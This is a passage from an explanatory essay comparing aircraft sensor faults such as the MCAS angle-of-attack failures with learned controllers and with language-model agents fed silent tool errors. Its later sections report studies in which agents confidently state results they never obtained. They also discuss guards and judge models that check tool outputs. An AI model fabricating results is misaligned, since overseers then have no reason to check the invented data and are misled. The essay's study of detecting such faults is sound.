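Software can usually handle a missing reading more easily than a false one, because it can tell that the reading is missing. Even so, *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots that sometimes lose their sensors, found that only a few studies had tested such losses systematically.

How much a missing input matters depends on whether another sensor carries the same information. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026) compares drone policies that received different inputs. The policy with all the inputs succeeded on every flight, and so did the one without rotation rates, because the drone's fast camera also picks up rotation. Removing the drone's speed from the inputs cut the success rate to 80%, because a single camera cannot measure absolute distances. Removing both cut it to 70%. These policies never had the missing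 inputs, so the test shows which information a drone needs, but not what happens when a sensor fails in mid-flight.

How long a sensor fault lasts also matters. *Learning to Fly* (2026) describes a test in which learned and classical drone controllers lose their view of a target with probability 0.2 at each time step. If the losses are independent, the average gap lasts 1.25 steps, and the chance of losing the view for ten given steps in a row is 0.2¹⁰, about one in 10 million. A controller could pass the test by briefly assuming that nothing has changed. That assumption would not have helped the Lufthansa aircraft, whose vanes stayed frozen for an hour and a half.

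*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) addresses camera blackouts of several seconds on a drone. The drone brakes, briefly retraces its path, and then continues, which adds roughly 9 to 14 seconds to the flight. The method still needs validation in physical flight. Airliners could not use it because they would stall if they stopped.

Training can also include sensor losses. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a memory of earlier steps and trained it with sensor readings that were intermittently invalid. The policy then lifted a real quadrotor off the ground from various starting positions and brought it to a stable hover, even in wind or with extra weight. But designers can train only for the faults they think of. Airbus had considered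 spikes from a single ADIRU on the A330, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### Readings with a constant error

The Lion Air vane kept working but read 21° too high. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a similar fault on learned robot policies by shifting a sensor reading, as might happen after a hard knock to a joint. None of the policies could move the robot afterwards. With further training, two versions returned close to their original performance over 100 practice episodes. A robot can fail many times and try again, but the recordings from Ethiopian 302 ended only five minutes after its vanes first gave different readings.

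Another approach is to estimate the error and subtract it. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor by reinforcement learning, without any faults and on the drone's heading alone, and then also used it for roll and pitch. A separate program, which was not learned, estimated the faults. If y is the reading and f̂ the estimated error, the controller received

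y − f̂.

In one simulation, two control faults began at 50 seconds, and constant errors began in two sensors at 60 and 70 seconds. The drone followed its intended path more closely with the estimator than without it, but Wafi presents the comparison only in graphs, without stating the size of the improvement.

It is also unclear how the estimator could have identified the sensor errors. Such a program can distinguish an error from a real change only if the two look different over time. Wafi gives a mathematical condition for this and notes that designers must check it for the faults they select. Under the paper's simplified equations of motion, a constant altitude error appears to fail the condition. A drone at 10 metres whose altimeter reads 2 metres too high behaves the same way, and produces the same readings, as a drone at 12 metres with an accurate altimeter. The same holds for the three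 angles, the only other quantities the simulated drone measures. To find a constant error, a controller needs another measurement that conflicts with the faulty reading.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) relies on such contradictions. An AI system predicts what its sensors should show and ignores sensors whose readings are too surprising. In simulated sensor failures, it consistently outperformed the other methods tested. But at least one sensor was always unaffected in these tests, and voting similarly assumes that most sensors are good. Surprising readings can also be correct, as they would be if a system trained only on normal flight encountered a real stall. The drone that hit the wall got into trouble because its autopilot rejected surprising but correct measurements.

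In the work closest to an airliner, *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a controller for a simulated jet. The controller completed a climbing turn with a jammed rudder and, in a separate test, with ice on the aircraft. It also coped with biased sensor noise, but that is probably a much milder fault than an angle-of-attack vane that jumps to 74.5° and stays there.

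### What a robustness certificate covers

Tests can cover only some of the errors a sensor might make. For small errors, researchers can prove how a learned policy will respond, and such a proof is called a robustness certificate. In the notation used earlier for hand-written controllers, with the policy π in place of K, the certificate typically states that, for every true state x in some range,

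if |y − x| ≤ ε, then π(y) ∈ A(x).

The command is acceptable as long as the reading y is within ε of the true value. Analysts have to derive ε from the trained network.

One way is to limit how quickly the command can change with the reading. Suppose that a policy sets the stabilizer from the angle of attack, and analysts prove that a change of 1° in the reading never changes the command by more than L degrees. Then

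|π(y) − π(x)| ≤ L |y − x|.

If L is 0.1 and the aircraft can tolerate a command that is wrong by 0.2°, the policy is safe for reading errors of up to 0.2/0.1 = 2°. For an error of 20°, the formula guarantees only that the command will be wrong by at most 2°, which is ten times what the aircraft can tolerate. The policy might still respond well to such an error, but the certificate doesn't show whether it would.

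A certificate that covers only small sensor errors cannot predict how a controller will respond to a large one. Suppose controllers A and B both leave the nose alone for angle-of-attack readings up to 14° and push it down above that, but B also ignores any reading above 20° as implausible. In ordinary flight, with a true angle between 0° and 10°, a vane that is wrong by no more than 2° reads at most 12°. Neither controller then pushes the nose down, so both earn the same certificate for errors up to 2°. But if the true angle is 3° and the vane reads 23°, an error of 20°, A pushes the nose down and B does nothing.

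Better training could not produce a certificate for 20° errors if the controller relies on a single reading. Suppose again that ordinary flight never exceeds 10° and that the wing stalls at 16°. A reading of 13° could come from a true angle of 10° with an error of +3°, or from a true angle of 16° with an error of −3°. The controller must hold the nose where it is in the first case and lower it in the second. No controller that receives only the 13° reading can be right in both cases, whether engineers wrote it or a computer learned it. A certificate for errors in both directions can therefore cover only errors smaller than 3°, half the difference between 10° and 16°. To tolerate larger errors, the controller needs more information, such as a second vane or an estimate from pitch and climb rate.

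Small errors can also accumulate over a flight. Suppose that an aircraft keeps a fraction a of any deviation from one time step to the next, and that each reading error adds at most bε. As long as a is less than 1, the total deviation stays below

bε / (1 − a).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and ε = 2°, the deviation can reach 4°, twice the error in the reading. If a is 1, the deviation can grow without limit. The 737 MAX stabilizer behaved this way because it stayed wherever MCAS had put it until someone moved it back. A certificate for a single command therefore does not show that a whole flight is safe.

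Xiang and colleagues needed no such bound for their MCAS proof because they assumed that the other vane was good. They also modelled a self-driving vehicle in which temperature settings and acceleration commands share one data line, and proved that a false temperature reading could not affect the vehicle's speed, however wrong it was. If designers can prevent an unreliable sensor from affecting a dangerous control, they don't need to know how large the sensor's errors might be.

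### When a tool returns a wrong answer

In this context, an AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases, file systems and online services. It uses the results to decide what to do next, so they serve as its sensor readings. A tool that reports an error resembles an ADIRU that marks its data as invalid. If a tool instead returns a wrong but plausible value, the agent receives a false reading, which researchers call a silent error.

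The 1,920 trials in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) suggest that agents rely heavily on explicit error messages to detect faults in their tools. Researchers inserted a fault at a chosen step of a longer task. Models trained to reason at length before answering noticed fewer faults than otherwise similar models. They took more actions but did not recover more often overall. Each fault occurred only once, so calling the tool again could have exposed it, whereas a persistent fault, such as a stuck vane, would give the same wrong answer every time.

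Silent errors also do more damage than explicit ones. *RITE* (2026) tested agents on online shopping tasks in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. The researchers placed a wrong value at a fixed point in each agent's record of the task, so every agent faced the same fault. This makes the comparison fairer than in many other tests, where an agent meets the fault only if it happens to call the faulty tool. Across all the models, silent errors cut the success rate to roughly half of what it was with correct values. Agents did better when the same step failed with an explicit message.

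An agent that receives bad data may stop and report the problem, or it may invent a result. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of the runs with a fault. In 6% to 26%, they confidently gave a specific result that they had never obtained. The failures began when an agent first received the bad data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal. A person can step in if the agent reports that the data are unavailable, but has no apparent reason to check a result the agent has confidently invented.

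In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the figures for right and wrong answers are more reliable than the descriptions of how the agents behaved. Two language models judged the same runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.91 when they compared answers with the truth, but only 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into types.

### Giving agents something to check against

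Agents make fewer mistakes when software tests the tool results for them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies silent failures in 15 real online services and uses relations that correct results must satisfy. For example, if N is the number of records in a database and N(c) the number that meet a condition c, then

N(c) + N(not c) = N.

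Suppose a shop has 500 orders and an agent queries a service for the number that are overdue. If the service silently ignores the overdue filter, it returns 500. The software then requests the number that are not overdue and gets 500 again. The two counts should add up to 500 but add up to 1,000, so at least one is wrong.

This check cannot detect every false result. If the service uses yesterday's copy of the database, it might report 40 overdue orders and 460 others. These counts add up correctly even if 60 orders are overdue today. Two frozen vanes can likewise give matching but false readings.

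The researchers also compared warning an agent with stopping it. Evidence of an error and the power to intervene were each of little use alone. When a second language model judged the results without a consistency check, about 70% of answers were wrong, whether the judge only gave advice (71.7%) or could block an answer (70.8%). Many agents that received a warning based on a check mentioned it and expressed less confidence, but their share of wrong answers stayed close to that of agents without any guard. The pilots near Amsterdam likewise identified the faulty altimeter and continued the approach.

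The researchers' own system, SilentGuard, combines the checks with enforcement. In a test with a fault rate of 25%, it answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. If unguarded agents answer every task, SilentGuard reduces the wrong answers per 100 tasks from about 25 to about 2, but leaves 33 tasks unanswered. Since 25 of the 100 tasks contain a fault, at least 8 of the unanswered ones have good data. Switching off an aircraft function when its sensors disagree similarly reduces dangerous actions but also prevents some useful ones.

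*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a less drastic method, also with some success. A second language model checked the tool outputs and gave the agent corrective instructions, and the agent then recovered correctly more often and made things up less often. This seems to conflict with the poor results of warnings in the SilentGuard experiments. Instructions may work better because they specify what the agent should do next, while a warning leaves the agent to decide.

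### Published comparisons with MCAS

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) uses MCAS as a case study of AI whose behaviour departs from what people want. It correctly identifies the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and the lack of pilot training, but wrongly states that the angle-of-attack sensor measured the aircraft's pitch. The mistake affects the argument because pilots can see pitch on their main displays and from the horizon, so if MCAS had used pitch, the crews could have seen directly that its reading was false.

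MCAS was a "static rule-based system", as the paper itself says shortly after wrongly calling it AI-driven. Tallam attributes the failure partly to goal misgeneralization, in which a learned system pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, but MCAS had not learned anything. Pilots could also override MCAS with the trim and cutout switches, although the paper claims it had no human override.

The paper's advice to use several sensors is sound, but letting such systems learn in real time, as it also recommends, is a bad idea, at least for a fault like this one. Feedback corrects a false reading only if it comes from a source other than the faulty sensor. The broken vane would have kept showing a high angle of attack after every nose-down movement, so a system that learned from it might have learned to push the nose down harder.

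Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare organisations, so their argument doesn't require MCAS to resemble AI. Normalization of deviance occurs when an organisation gradually comes to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong so far. They attribute it to four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, a structure that keeps safety information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in AI companies today. They also confuse angle of attack with pitch, describing a high angle as a nose pitched steeply upward.

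The argument about oversight fits the MAX well. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, just as AI companies largely define and run the safety evaluations of their own models. The international review of the MAX found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, which also supports the claim that an organisation can follow its safety procedures and still produce a dangerous system.

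MCAS is a weaker example of false confidence from past success. The MAX had been in service for less than two years when Lion Air 610 crashed, so Boeing had no long series of harmless false activations to get used to. Two other cases are much better examples. In 2004, five years before the crash near Amsterdam, Boeing reviewed two false activations of the autothrottle's retard mode and concluded that there was no safety problem. Airbus kept classifying the loss of airspeed readings as "major" after repeated events that ended safely, until Air France 447 crashed.

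Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with exceptionally thorough records. They acknowledge that these cases can show how such a drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster, and that AI companies' changes to their safety policies could reflect learning instead of drift. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether the changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Nobody has yet done this systematically, so the claim about AI companies remains a reasonable hypothesis.

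### How far the comparison goes

MCAS and an AI agent can share three weaknesses: they act on unchecked input, they have the authority to act on it, and people are relied on to catch their mistakes. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might pay a customer because a database record wrongly shows that a parcel never arrived. If the agent reports the refund with complete confidence, the employee overseeing it has no more reason to investigate than a MAX crew had to suspect a faulty vane without an "AOA DISAGREE" alert.

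But an agent can look for other evidence. It could check the courier's tracking page before paying, whereas MCAS had no step for checking the second vane. This helps only if the agent suspects an error or has to check every time, and the experiments with silent errors suggest that agents often suspect nothing. The second source must also be independent, because the shop's record and the tracking page will match even when both are wrong if they copy the same faulty scan.

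Agents also receive far more varied inputs. A vane produces one number, and an engineer can set a limit beyond which no airliner could be flying. A tool may return a paragraph, a table or an image, and few of these have an obvious limit. Small errors are also hard to define. "Delivered" and "not delivered" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, so a certificate for small errors means little without a sensible way to measure them. Agents commonly read all their tool results as one continuous text, so any result can influence any action unless designers separate them, as in the vehicle whose temperature sensor could not affect its speed.

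Finally, aircraft engineers can estimate how often a vane fails, however imperfectly, but there is no comparable figure for the countless tools an agent might use. Without it, nobody can tell how useful a warning system will be. In the SilentGuard experiments, a judge that could see the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. If p is the share of runs with a fault, the chance that a flagged run really has one is

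0.824p / [0.824p + 0.139(1 − p)].

About two flags in three are correct when the fault rate is 25%, but only about one in 18 is correct when it is 1%. People who see that many false alarms may soon start ignoring the flags.
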